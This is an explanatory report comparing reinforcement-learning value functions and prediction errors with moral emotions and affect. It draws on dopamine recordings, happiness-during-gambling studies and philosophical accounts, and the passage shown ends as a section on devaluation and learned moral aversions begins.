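# Whether learned value functions in AI systems play the informational role of moral emotions

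## Moral emotions, value functions and the question of their shared role

Moral emotions, such as guilt, sympathy, gratitude and indignation, concern right and wrong or the interests of other people. In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, a system learns what to do from a numerical signal of how well things went, called reward. A value function is a learned estimate of future reward. Many psychologists hold that emotions inform people about their situation, partly by condensing past experience into a feeling that something is good or bad, and some AI researchers think value estimates play a similar role.

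Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, compared emotions to value functions in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever* on November 25, 2025. They had been discussing a man who lost his emotions to brain damage and became very bad at making decisions. When asked for the machine-learning analogy for emotions, Sutskever said, "It should be some kind of a value function thing." He added that there was no great analogy, because value functions did not then play a prominent role in what people were doing.

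A few minutes later Sutskever suggested instead that emotions modulate the human value function in some way that evolution hardcoded. If an emotion is a value estimate, dread about a plan is a forecast that the plan will go badly, and experience can revise it. If emotions only modulate the estimate, part of what people feel is fixed in advance and learning has to work around it. Sutskever also called emotions relatively simple, and thought this might be why they still serve people in a world so different from the one in which they evolved. The commentary *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) disputes that emotions are simple, noting that most people would struggle to distinguish, for example, shame from guilt. In the same exchange Sutskever said that humans have a decent number of social emotions, which other mammals may lack, but he did not say how these would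 fit the comparison with value functions.

### Reward, value and prediction error

A taxi driver new to a city can illustrate the terms reward, value function and policy. The tip a passenger leaves at the end of each ride is the reward, the number that marks an outcome as good or bad for learning. After some months, the driver can sense at any point in a ride what tip to expect, and that sense is a value function. The driver's way of choosing streets is the policy, the part of a system that chooses actions or, in a language model, the next words.

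Suppose the driver expects a tip of $5, turns into a street full of roadworks and now expects $2. Nobody has paid anything yet, but the driver can already learn that the turn was a mistake. The signal for this is the prediction error, the difference between how well things turned out and how well the learner expected them to turn out. Computed step by step it is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the estimated value of the situation before the turn, V(s′) is the estimated value after it, r is any reward received in between, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 1, the turn gives δ = 0 + 2 − 5 = −3. The learner lowers its estimate for the earlier situation by a fraction of 3, and the policy becomes less likely to choose that turn.

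Sutskever gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows, without finishing the game, that something went wrong. Without a value function, a system attempts the whole task, receives a grade at the end, and uses that one grade as the training signal for every action along the way. He thought that a value function makes training more efficient, but that anything one can do with it "you can do without, just more slowly." He gave emotions a larger role, suspecting that people need them to function as agents at all.

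Many tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, produce no numerical reward like a taxi driver's tip. For these, engineers build a reward model. They show people pairs of outputs, record which one each person prefers, and train a network to turn those preferences into a score. The taxi company could do the same by asking passengers which of two rides they liked better and training a program to score the rides that nobody rated. A reward model usually scores a finished output, whereas a value function makes forecasts while the work is still under way. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of emotion-like mechanisms in AI, points out that training on such preferences teaches a system which comforting phrases raters liked, but not whether its words helped anyone.

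### What makes an emotion moral

In *The Moral Emotions*, Jonathan Haidt (2003) defines moral emotions as those linked to the welfare of society as a whole, or at least of people other than the one who judges or acts. In his account, these emotions arise easily in people who have no stake in the event, as when a reader becomes angry at a report of injustice to strangers, and they incline people to act in ways that benefit others or uphold the social order. Both features come in degrees, so anger over ethnic cleansing is fully a moral emotion, while rage over sexual frustration hardly is. Haidt sorts the main moral emotions into four families: contempt, anger and disgust, felt in condemning others; shame, embarrassment and guilt, which concern the self; compassion for those who suffer; and gratitude and elevation, the uplift people feel at someone else's goodness.

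He also defines the moral emotions as the difference between ordinary emotional life and that of a perfectly selfish creature, who cooperates only when she expects a net gain. She may feel bad when she loses something, but she has no reaction when good or bad things happen to other people.

This creature could have a value function that predicted her own payoffs exactly. So a resemblance between value functions and emotions in general does not explain the moral emotions unless the reward, or something else in the system, depends on how others fare.

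### Feelings as information

The psychologist Norbert Schwarz (2010), in *Feelings-as-Information Theory*, holds that people use their feelings as they use any other evidence, in effect asking themselves how they feel about a matter when they judge it. He and Gerald Clore first tested the idea in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They had 61 undergraduates describe a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail and then rate their satisfaction with life. The students sat in a small, odd room, and the experimenters told some of them that it might make them feel elated and others that it might depress them.

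Sad students who could blame the room for their mood rated their lives about as highly as students whose mood nobody had manipulated. Sad students who believed that the room should have cheered them up gave lower ratings. These results count against the rival explanation at the time, that a sad mood lowers ratings by bringing sad facts to mind. If that were the cause, the story about the room should have made no difference, especially since the students had just recalled a sad event. The story affected ratings only for sad moods. Schwarz later argued that this was because sadness encourages the analytic thinking needed to trace a feeling to its source.

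In a second experiment, Schwarz and Clore interviewed 84 people by telephone on sunny or rainy days and found lower life satisfaction in the rain, except when the interviewer had first asked about the weather. The statistics blog Data Colada compared this with a later replication that followed the same people over time, and judged the existing data "overwhelmingly inconsistent" with an effect of current weather on reported satisfaction. It added that the theory could still be right. The room experiment does not depend on the weather result, but its sample was small, with 61 students spread over several conditions.

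Clore had earlier worked on a model in which rewards make people like whoever is present, because the rewards make them feel good. Schwarz recalls that Clore came to wonder why people "don't all end up falling in love with the paymaster." One answer, suggested by the room experiment, is that people set a feeling aside once they have another explanation for it. The prediction-error rule has no such step. It adjusts the estimate for whatever situation preceded the reward, so a learner that cannot distinguish payday from the paymaster will come to value the paymaster.

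Feelings can convey more than whether something is good or bad. Anger and sadness both follow a loss, but anger arises when a person sees someone else as having caused it. The two emotions differ in their appraisal, the evaluation of an event that determines which emotion a person feels. Moods convey little beyond valence, which is how positive or negative the state is.

*Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, by Paul Slovic, Peters and colleagues, describes a process closer to a value function. They use "affect" to mean a sense of goodness or badness that comes quickly and automatically, with or without awareness. Images in a person's mind carry positive or negative markers from experience, and people consult this "affect pool" when they make judgments. They call this the affect heuristic because consulting the pool is easier than weighing pros and cons or searching memory for examples.

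The main evidence comes from judgments of risk and benefit. Risky activities tend to bring high benefits, but people tend to judge riskier activities as less beneficial. Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that this inverse relation was tied to how good or bad people felt about the activity. Finucane and colleagues then changed the feeling by giving participants information about only the risk or only the benefit of each of three technologies. Judgments of the other quantity changed too, although the information didn't address it. Under time pressure, the inverse relation grew much stronger. These results are good evidence that one overall impression influenced both judgments.

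But the affect pool handles probability differently from a value function. A value function estimates expected reward, so a one-in-10,000 chance of a jackpot is worth a thousand times as much as a one-in-10-million chance of the same jackpot. The two tickets are likely to feel much alike. Slovic and colleagues also cite Rottenstreich and Hsee's finding that when a gamble's outcome is emotionally powerful, the gamble's appeal barely changes even when the probability goes from 0.99 to 0.01. The wording of a probability also matters. Of clinicians who read that 20 of every 100 patients like Mr. Jones would commit a violent act, 41 percent would have refused to discharge him, compared with 21 percent of those who read that such patients had a 20 percent chance of violence.

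The philosopher Peter Railton gives affect a wider function in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020). He defines it as the brain's capacity to combine several streams of information and evaluation, and to use the result to redirect attention, perception, memory, inference, motivation and readiness to act in a coordinated way. He notes that brain regions associated with affect also support probabilistic learning and the comparison of options, but cautions that a definitive picture of the neural basis of ethical thought is a long way off. He had already used this view of affect as a flexible learning system to answer doubts about moral intuition in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014).

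Railton's definition requires more of a machine than the affect heuristic does. A value estimate may change which action a system picks, but the definition of a value function does not require a drop in the estimate to change what the system attends to or recalls. Railton thinks a system without feelings could still respond to the ethically relevant features of a situation if it modeled other people's internal states well and gave weight to their goals, much as a program might translate a nostalgic line of verse well without feeling nostalgic.

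Sabine Roeser, another philosopher, makes the strongest claim for moral emotions. The commentary *Are Moral Emotions Key to Informed Risk Decisions?* describes her view that they are felt value judgments, comparable to sense perception, through which people directly detect the moral value of an action or situation. Schwarz and Slovic don't need this claim, because a feeling can be useful evidence of how a person responds to something without being a perception of what is right.

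### Sotala's proposal

Nearly ten years before Sutskever's interview, *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) used the comparison to define human values. Sotala wanted to know what an AI designed to learn human values should look for. He found the economist's notion of a preference, a function that outputs a choice, inadequate because it leaves out the reasons behind the choice and so gives no guidance when the world changes. For example, American law once gave landowners everything above their land to an indefinite height. After the airplane was invented, people had to decide what that ownership had been for, and a record of the old preference alone could not have settled the question.

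Sotala's argument starts from evolution. Animals cannot observe their own lifetime reproductive success, so natural selection favored those that found things that tended to accompany it rewarding. An animal that learns from such rewards needs a value function, and it learns efficiently only if it treats situations as similar when they lead to similar rewards. Sotala suggests that concepts do this grouping. He cites the Atari-playing agent that DeepMind published in 2015, whose internal representation of Space Invaders placed screens of similar value close together even when they looked different. He proposes that human values are concepts that abstract over situations in which people have received rewards, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. Because concepts also come with affect, that affect may encode at least part of the brain's value function.

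For this to work, affect has to behave like a value function. It should depend on the organism's state, and it does. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but salt-deprived rats both want and like them. Affect should also spread backward from an outcome to the situations that lead to it. A person who fears snakes may turn down trips to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion on which someone might suggest one. Sotala likens this to an agent passing the value of one state back to the states before it. The analogy holds only loosely, and he concedes that the framework is not yet specific enough to make novel predictions.

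Sotala's main reservation is that wanting and liking are distinct. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge showed that they have separate neural processes, so an intervention can suppress one and leave the other intact. If people can want what they do not like, the value function may not lie wholly in affect. Sotala focuses on liking because his intuition is that the values people care about most involve it, while wanting without liking seems more like compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture. His focus on liking is also a choice about which values should count, and evidence about how the brain stores value cannot settle that choice.

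Sotala also treats emotions as sources of reward. He suggests that evolution made emotions rewarding when they reflect desirable states and punishing when they reflect undesirable ones. He does not use guilt as an example, but on this view the pang after a betrayal would be a negative reward, and the later reluctance to betray anyone would be the learned value. He cites an experiment by Marinier and Laird in which a simulated agent that received frequent feedback from simple appraisals of its own progress learned faster than one that received feedback only at the goal. If Sotala is right, Sutskever's two suggestions are compatible, since built-in emotional reactions would shape a value function that feelings also express.

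### A working test

The comparison concerns what the signals do, and it neither settles nor depends on whether AI systems are conscious. Li and colleagues similarly define artificial emotion as integrating emotion states into a system's representations and decisions, without implying that the system feels anything as humans do.

The sources above describe different parts of the informational role, but none lists them together. The five-part test below is this report's own and applies equally to a human feeling and to a number inside a machine.

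1. Summary: the state condenses many past outcomes, so that the agent need not recall them one by one.
2. Availability at choice: the state is present when the agent decides and affects the decision. A score that exists only during training does not meet this condition, even if it shaped the policy that now chooses.
3. Correction: new evidence changes the state. For people this includes evidence about where the feeling came from, as with the students who blamed the room.
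4. Extension to new cases: the state applies to situations the agent has never met, and does so because they resemble earlier ones in a way that matters.
5. Moral content: the state varies with what is at stake for others, or with whether someone has done wrong, and not only with the agent's own payoff.

A strong chess program that learned its value function from play satisfies the first, second and fourth conditions, because its estimate condenses many games, guides each move and covers positions nobody has played before. It satisfies the third as long as training continues. It fails the fifth because its estimate concerns only who will win.

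## Dopamine, prediction error and how people feel

A chess program that learns from play corrects its own forecasts, and the brains of people and other animals seem to do something similar. Certain neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine in short bursts, which follow prediction error so closely that many neuroscientists take them to be the brain's version of it. Researchers can therefore test whether feelings are related to learned value. They can record the signal in animals and switch it on and off, and they can raise dopamine in people with a drug and ask them how they feel.

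### The rule, trial by trial

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto brought the temporal-difference rule into psychology and biology in the early 1980s. It starts from the prediction error in the taxi example, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), and moves the earlier estimate by a fraction of that error:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The fraction α is the learning rate. Suppose a monkey sees a light, waits a moment and gets a drop of juice worth 1. Let γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let every value start at 0. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the moment before the light keeps a value of 0.

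The learner computes three prediction errors on each trial. When the light comes on, the error is V(light) − 0. When the wait begins, it is V(wait) − V(light). When the juice arrives, it is 1 − V(wait), because nothing follows the juice.

On the first trial, only the juice is a surprise, and its error of 1 raises V(wait) to 0.5. On the second trial, the monkey goes from the light, valued at 0, to the wait, valued at 0.5. This produces an error of 0.5, which raises V(light) to 0.25. The juice is now less of a surprise, with an error of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

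| Trial | Error at the light | Error as the wait begins | Error at the juice | V(light) afterwards | V(wait) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The errors in each row add up to 1, apart from rounding, because the estimates cancel and only the reward remains. Learning moves the surprise to the earliest event that predicts the juice rather than removing it. If the juice then does not come, the error at the moment it was due is 0 − 1 = −1.

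### What the recordings showed

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared this rule with recordings from single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received juice if it touched a lever after a small light came on. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as it saw the light, and the neurons fired in response to the light instead of the juice.

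When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped well below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. This was more than a second after the light, with no cue in between to mark the time. The last row of the table shows the same pattern. In later recordings, the neurons again fired a burst at the juice when it arrived half a second earlier or later than usual.

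Schultz and colleagues also noted that such a signal leaves out information. The neurons responded much the same way to a morsel of apple and to juice, and puffs of air to the hand or drops of salt water in the mouth did not excite them. They warned that an agent that learned only from this one number might learn to approach food when it was thirsty.

In the table, part of the error passes through the wait as it moves back from the juice to the light. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports no such movement in real neurons. Their response to the juice fades while their response to the light grows. Other versions of the rule reproduce this pattern.

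The same review reports that 75 to 80 percent of dopamine neurons respond to an unexpected reward within a tenth of a second, and that the response grows with the difference between the reward the animal got and the one it expected. In one stricter test, each cue signaled two equally likely amounts of juice. The larger amount in each pair drew the same burst, although these amounts differed up to tenfold between cues. The response therefore depends on how good an outcome is for its setting, so the size of a burst alone does not show how much the animal received. Rewards that never change stop drawing a response, which Schultz suggests may be one reason people always want more.

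Recordings show only that dopamine bursts and prediction errors occur together. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reviews two experiments that tested whether the bursts cause learning. Both used genetically modified rats whose dopamine neurons responded to light from an implanted fiber.

The first experiment relied on an effect called blocking. Rats learned that one cue meant food, and then got the same food after that cue and a new one together. Rats normally learn little about the new cue, because they already expect the food. But when the experimenters activated the dopamine neurons as the food arrived, the rats did learn about it. In the second experiment, rats learned that each of two cues meant one pellet. They then received the expected two pellets when the cues appeared together, but the experimenters briefly silenced the dopamine neurons as the pellets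 arrived. The rats later responded less to both cues, as if they had received less food than expected.

A stimulated burst can even replace the reward. In *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations*, a paper from November 2025, mice turned a wheel left or right to get a one-second activation of their own dopamine neurons, with no other reward. One direction had a 70 percent chance of triggering the activation and the other had a 10 percent chance. When the experimenters swapped the probabilities without warning, the mice adjusted.

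The evidence is thinner for bad outcomes. Schultz (2013), in *Updating dopamine reward signals*, estimates that painful or unpleasant events excite 5 to 15 percent of dopamine neurons. More often, such events suppress the neurons, whose firing rate can't fall far because it is only three to five times a second at rest. He argues that a complete stop can still be a strong signal, since people notice the lights going out in a dim auditorium more than the lights getting three times brighter. Even so, the 1997 paper left open whether other systems turn a missing reward into something like a punishment, and people may need those systems to learn what to dread.

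### Refinements and rivals

The juice example involves model-free learning, because the learner stores a number for the light without representing why juice follows it. Dopamine neurons also seem to draw on model-based learning, in which an animal predicts consequences from a representation of how its surroundings work. Schultz describes monkeys that had seen the link between positions and rewards reverse many times. After another reversal, their dopamine neurons switched responses after one trial, before the monkeys had received any reward at the newly correct position. The neurons may still be computing the difference between outcome and forecast, but using a better forecast.

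A learner with one value estimate cannot tell a gamble that pays 0 or 10 with equal chance from a sure payment of 5, because both have the same expected value. Another refinement is to suppose that the brain keeps two estimates. The optimistic one moves by 0.3 of every good surprise and 0.1 of every bad one, and the pessimistic one does the reverse. For the gamble, the optimistic estimate settles at 7.5, where 0.3 × (10 − V) equals 0.1 × V, and the pessimistic one settles at 2.5. For the sure payment, both settle at 5. The gap between them reflects how uncertain the outcome is.

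Researchers call this distributional reinforcement learning because the learner represents the spread of possible outcomes as well as the average. *Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (2025) assumes, with some experimental support, that the two sets of values belong to two groups of neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that receives much of the dopamine. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the approach to model optimism and pessimism in simulated agents that learn alongside one another. A person can be hopeful and afraid about the same gamble, and two estimates could represent that better than one. But these are models of learning, and they were not fitted to people's reports of their feelings.

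A more serious challenge is that dopamine may not signal prediction error at all. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* (2025) describes a rival account, Adjusted Net Contingency of Causal Relation (ANCCR), in which an animal that receives something important, such as a reward, looks back for its cause. It compares how strong its memory of a cue is when rewards arrive with how strong that memory is at other times. The difference is large for a bell that rings just before most rewards and seldom otherwise, and small for one that rings all day.

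*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (Burke, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence for looking back. The researchers taught thirsty mice that a brief tone meant sugar water. In an hour of daily training, one group of 19 mice had 50 trials about a minute apart, and another group of 19 had 6 trials ten minutes apart. The widely spaced group began to lick at the tone after an average of 8.8 trials. The closely spaced group took an average of 94, excluding two mice that never learned.

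Both groups had therefore learned after roughly the same total time, and nine out of ten trials in the faster schedule had added nothing. The dopamine response to the tone also appeared after 36 trials in the faster schedule and 3.6 in the slower one. Two further groups, with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds, also differed about tenfold in the number of trials they needed. When the mice learned from electric shocks instead of sugar, tripling the gap cut the number of trials they needed to a third.

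In the temporal-difference rule, α is a free parameter. An engineer could fit these results by making α ten times larger when rewards are ten times rarer, but the rule doesn't explain why α should change that way. Burke and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each reward triggers learning about what came before it. Their result is strong evidence against the usual view that every pairing of cue and reward produces a fixed amount of learning. It is less direct evidence against prediction error itself, since a new rule for α could be added.

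The dispute continues over experiments in which extra rewards weaken a learned link between a cue and a reward. Qian and colleagues found that an animal's response to the cue weakens more when the extra rewards arrive unannounced than when another cue announces them. They took this as support for the view that animals learn by forecasting rewards rather than by looking back from them. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (2026) replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike. If so, every announced reward would still have followed "a cue," which would protect the original link.

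The two accounts differ on how a feeling might attach to the wrong thing. Clore asked why people do not fall in love with the paymaster. Under ANCCR, a paymaster whom the workers see all week would get little credit for the money, because their memory of him is no stronger on payday than on other days. A paymaster who appears only on payday would get the credit under either account. Neither ANCCR nor the prediction-error rule has a step for setting a feeling aside once its source is known.

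### An equation for momentary happiness

The animal experiments measure behavior and neurons. To connect prediction error with feeling, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, asked people how happy they were while they gambled. Twenty-six adults each started with £20 and made 150 choices in a brain scanner, each between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Prizes went up to £3. After every two or three choices, they moved a slider to answer the question "How happy are you at this moment?"

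The equation that best explained the answers was

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ f^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ f^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ f^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over the trials j up to trial t. CR is a sure amount that the person chose, EV is the average payoff of a gamble that the person chose, and RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's actual result minus that average. The weights differ from person to person, and w₀ is a baseline. The forgetting factor f lies between 0 and 1 and makes older events count less, unlike γ in the temporal-difference rule, which discounts future rewards.

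All three weights were positive on average, and the weight on errors (w₃) was larger than the weight on expectations (w₂). The same outcome can therefore raise or lower happiness, depending on what else might have happened. A gamble between winning £2 and nothing has an average of £1, so ending with nothing gives an error of −1. The trial adds w₂ − w₃, which is negative, and happiness falls. A gamble between nothing and losing £2 has an average of −£1, so ending with nothing gives an error of +1. The trial adds w₃ − w₂, which is positive, and happiness rises.

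For any gamble that pays R, the total contribution to happiness is w₃R − (w₃ − w₂)EV. Higher expectations therefore make a given result feel worse, but they feel good until the result arrives. In a further experiment with 21 people, participants did not see the outcome of half the gambles, and a good expectation still raised their happiness. Rutledge and colleagues argue that telling airline passengers of a 50 percent chance of a six-hour delay, before telling them the delay is one hour, should leave the average passenger happier overall, though they add that the tactic might have other drawbacks for the airline.

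On average, the equation explained 47 percent of the variation in a person's happiness ratings. The mean forgetting factor was 0.61, so a win five trials ago had 8 percent of the effect of a win just now. Participants earned about £28 over the session, but their happiness did not rise significantly as they earned more. It went from 60 to 54 on a 100-point scale, a change well within what chance could produce. In a version of the task that showed total earnings throughout, the ratings could still be explained without using those totals.

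A phone game with the same kind of choices drew a much larger sample, 18,420 unpaid players. The researchers split them into 92 groups of 200, and all three weights were positive in every group. In *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being*, Vanhasbroeck, Devos and colleagues (2021) repeated the study with a plan registered in advance. FORRT, a group that catalogs replications, lists theirs as a success that mostly confirmed the original results. So the equation is unusually well supported for a finding about feelings, at least feelings about small gambles.

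Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the equation to depression and anxiety in *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics*. They ran five experiments with 2,043 participants, 901 of whom only filled in questionnaires. In the four gambling experiments, a version of the equation with an added term for drift over time explained between 47 and 69 percent of the variation in mood. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so the researchers statistically separated the traits specific to each. People with more depression-specific traits reacted less to prediction errors, and people with more anxiety-specific traits reacted more. The links were weak, and the one for anxiety became reliable only after the researchers combined three groups of participants.

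Happiness is linked less directly to dopamine than to prediction error. In the scanner, activity in the ventral striatum during the gambles correlated with the happiness people later reported, and the same three quantities explained this activity. But a test of whether the activity mediated the effect of events on happiness found no significant result. Rutledge and colleagues suggest this may be because the task required no learning. When people rated their happiness, the ratings correlated instead with activity in the right anterior insula, which earlier work had linked to awareness of the body and of emotion.

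They therefore proposed that dopamine changes people's reactions to particular events but not their overall mood. The next experiment raised dopamine with levodopa (L-DOPA), a drug that the brain turns into dopamine. Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015) describes how 30 healthy adults gambled once on the drug and once on a placebo. On the placebo they were happier after large wins than after small ones, but on the drug they were equally happy after both. The drug also led them to take more risks to win money, regardless of the size of the possible prize, but not to avoid losing it.

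The team speculated that the drug might have made the dopamine response similar for rewards of all sizes. The summary of the study, *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, says only that dopamine raised happiness from some rewards. It also says that the extra risk-taking is better explained by a stronger pull toward possible rewards than by a change in how people weigh risk.

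### Errors about chances, not prizes

In the gambling task people saw the odds, so an outcome taught them nothing they could use later. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, designed a task in which some prediction errors were useful and others were not. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. They could see the prize for each car, which varied at random, but had to learn each car's chance of winning from the results. In one version the same car was better for all 80 trials, winning 80 percent of the time, and in the other the better car changed every 20 trials.

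Suppose a person thinks a car has an 80 percent chance of winning a race, and it wins. The probability prediction error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, whether the prize was 10 points or 90. The reward prediction error also depends on the prize. It is 10 − 8 = 2 points for the smaller prize and 90 − 72 = 18 points for the larger. The person can learn about the car from the probability error, but the size of the prize doesn't help them predict the next race.

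In both versions of the task, a model built on probability errors explained the happiness ratings much better than one built on reward errors with the same number of parameters. The best model, which also included the estimated chance of winning, explained 58 percent of the variation in the stable version and 62 percent in the changing one. Participants gave prizes and probabilities about equal weight when choosing, but the size of the prize had little to do with how happy they then felt.

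Blain and Rutledge propose that mood is tied more to learning about the world than to reward. But a simpler model that included only wins and losses fitted the ratings about as well, and people may just enjoy winning a race. Participants rated their happiness at about 64 after a win and 35 after a loss. The experiment shows that happiness need not follow reward size, but it is weaker evidence that happiness follows the particular error people learn from.

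Mood also differed from learning in that it did not adjust when the better car kept changing. Participants learned about three times faster in that version, with an average learning rate of 0.47 against 0.16, which makes sense because old results go out of date quickly. But past races affected their happiness over about the same number of trials in both versions. If mood simply reflected the learning process, it should have changed along with the learning rate.

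### Mood as momentum

The happiness equation describes what changes mood, but not what mood is useful for. In *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016) propose that mood speeds up learning when many things change at once. In their theory, mood is in effect a running average of recent surprises, and it affects how good the next outcome seems.

Their example is an animal looking for fruit. The standard rule learns about each tree separately, which is wasteful when a rainy month has improved all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the animal expects 4 fruits from each of three trees and now finds 6 on each. With a learning rate of 0.5, a learner without mood raises each estimate to 5.

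If the animal also has a mood, m, its perception of the fruit changes. The mood starts at 0, moves halfway toward each new error, and is added to the number of fruits on the tree. At the first tree the error is 2, so the tree's estimate rises to 5 and m becomes 1. The 6 fruits on the second tree then seem like 7, so the error is 3, its estimate rises to 5.5 and m becomes 2. The third tree seems to have 8 fruits, so the error is 4 and its estimate reaches 6, the correct number, in a single visit.

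Mood can also go wrong in the same example. After the third tree, m is 3. Back at the first tree, the 6 fruits seem like 9, so the error is 4 and the estimate jumps from 5 to 7, which is too high. Mood keeps rising although the trees have stopped improving. Eldar and colleagues suggest that this kind of loop may contribute to mood disorders. A good mood makes outcomes look better, which brings more good surprises, until expectations are so high that ordinary outcomes disappoint and the loop reverses. In bipolar disorder, such swings could continue with no change in the person's circumstances. They also suggest that learning too little from bad outcomes could lead to depression, because expectations stay too high and the person keeps being disappointed.

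In one experiment, participants learned about a set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, then learned about a second set with similar odds. When they later chose between machines from the two sets, those who had won on the wheel preferred the second set, which they had played in a better mood, and those who had lost preferred the first. The effect appeared in people who described themselves as emotionally unstable, with 28 in each group. The result supports the claim that mood changes what people learn from a reward, but it doesn't show that this helps them. Here it misled them, because the wheel had nothing to do with the machines.

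*Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* (2026) treats models of mood as momentum as one of several groups of models that researchers fit to mood ratings. These models are relevant to the comparison with value functions because mood, unlike the standard rule, would carry information from one source of reward to others without the learner having to work out what they have in common. The drawback is that the learner would apply this information to everything, including things to which it is irrelevant.

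### Wanting and liking

So far "happiness" has covered both looking forward to something and enjoying it. Berridge separates wanting, the pull toward a reward, from liking, the pleasure of having it. He and his colleagues first found that the two could be separated in rats. In his 2018 review, *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he argues that experiments on people have since confirmed the distinction. Amphetamine and levodopa cause surges of dopamine. The size of the surge matches how much more of the drug people want, but is only weakly related to how much they report liking it.

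Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012), in *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, gave healthy volunteers two doses of levodopa and found that neither changed their positive mood. Most earlier work on people had used stimulants, which raise several chemical messengers at once, so this was a cleaner test of dopamine. Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009), in *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, found that people who took levodopa while imagining good future events afterwards expected more pleasure from them. Expecting to enjoy something is closer to wanting than to liking, so this fits Berridge's view.

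The gambling study with levodopa fits less well, because participants on the drug reported being happier after small wins. Berridge could reply that happiness ratings during a run of gambles also reflect eagerness for the next one, and that the effect appeared in 30 people and only for some rewards. Rutledge's team could reply that dopamine can change how an event feels without raising mood in general. The evidence is not enough to choose between these replies, but it does rule out the simple view that dopamine is pleasure. Some people who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease gamble compulsively, which may be a case of wanting that has grown without a matching growth in liking.

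In terms of the temporal-difference rule, a natural reading is that dopamine helps attach value to the light and make the monkey reach for the lever, while liking belongs with the reward r, which the rule takes as given. Sotala suspected that the values people care about most involve liking. If he and this reading are both right, the value signal that neuroscientists understand best is the wrong one for his proposal.

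### How much of affect is prediction error?

Sutskever compared emotions to a value function, but momentary happiness behaves more like a prediction error. A person with high expectations has a high value estimate, so an ordinary result makes that person less happy. The terms for sure amounts and expected values also fit this reading, because an offer worth £1 that arrives when nothing was expected is a prediction error of 1. Momentary happiness is also a poor summary of the past, since events more than ten trials old have almost no effect on it. The stored value that the errors have built up summarizes long experience. Slovic's affect pool, the sense of good or bad that comes with an image, matches that stored value better than momentary happiness does.

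Prediction error can explain how people feel only if it is about reward. Trapp, Guitart-Masip and Schröger (2022), in *A link between age, affect, and predictions?*, point out that an error about reward is good or bad, while an error in predicting a sight or a movement has no such sign set from outside. They suggest that in perception the brain may treat a correct prediction as a reward in itself, and people tend to prefer patterns they can predict. The error used to train a language model to predict the next word likewise measures accuracy, not whether the events in the text are good or bad.

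The experiments also provide little evidence about what distinguishes one emotion from another. Anger and sadness can follow the same loss, and so the same prediction error, and a one-dimensional happiness slider could not have shown which one a person felt. At most, prediction error explains some of the valence of a feeling and how it changes from moment to moment.

None of these experiments is about morality. The rewards were juice, sugar water, points and small sums of money, and each went to whoever was choosing. Haidt's perfectly selfish creature could have given the same results in all of them. The 2026 study *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility* has since added a partner's outcomes to the happiness equation, but the equation also works without them.

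## Learned moral aversions as stored values

Prediction errors can also teach people to avoid harming others. In 2013 the psychologist Fiery Cushman and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett each proposed that some moral intuitions are learned values attached to actions. On this view, a person's reluctance to push someone off a bridge is the same kind of quantity as the value a monkey learns for a light that comes before juice. The reluctance summarizes what happened after earlier pushes, but doesn't include the reasons they were bad.

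### The sated rat

Both proposals rest on a distinction between two ways of learning, which psychologists separate with a procedure called devaluation. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it loses interest in food and put it back with the lever. Under some conditions the rat keeps pressing. Ayars (2016) notes in *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* that this happens, for example, when a brain lesion stops the rat from planning.

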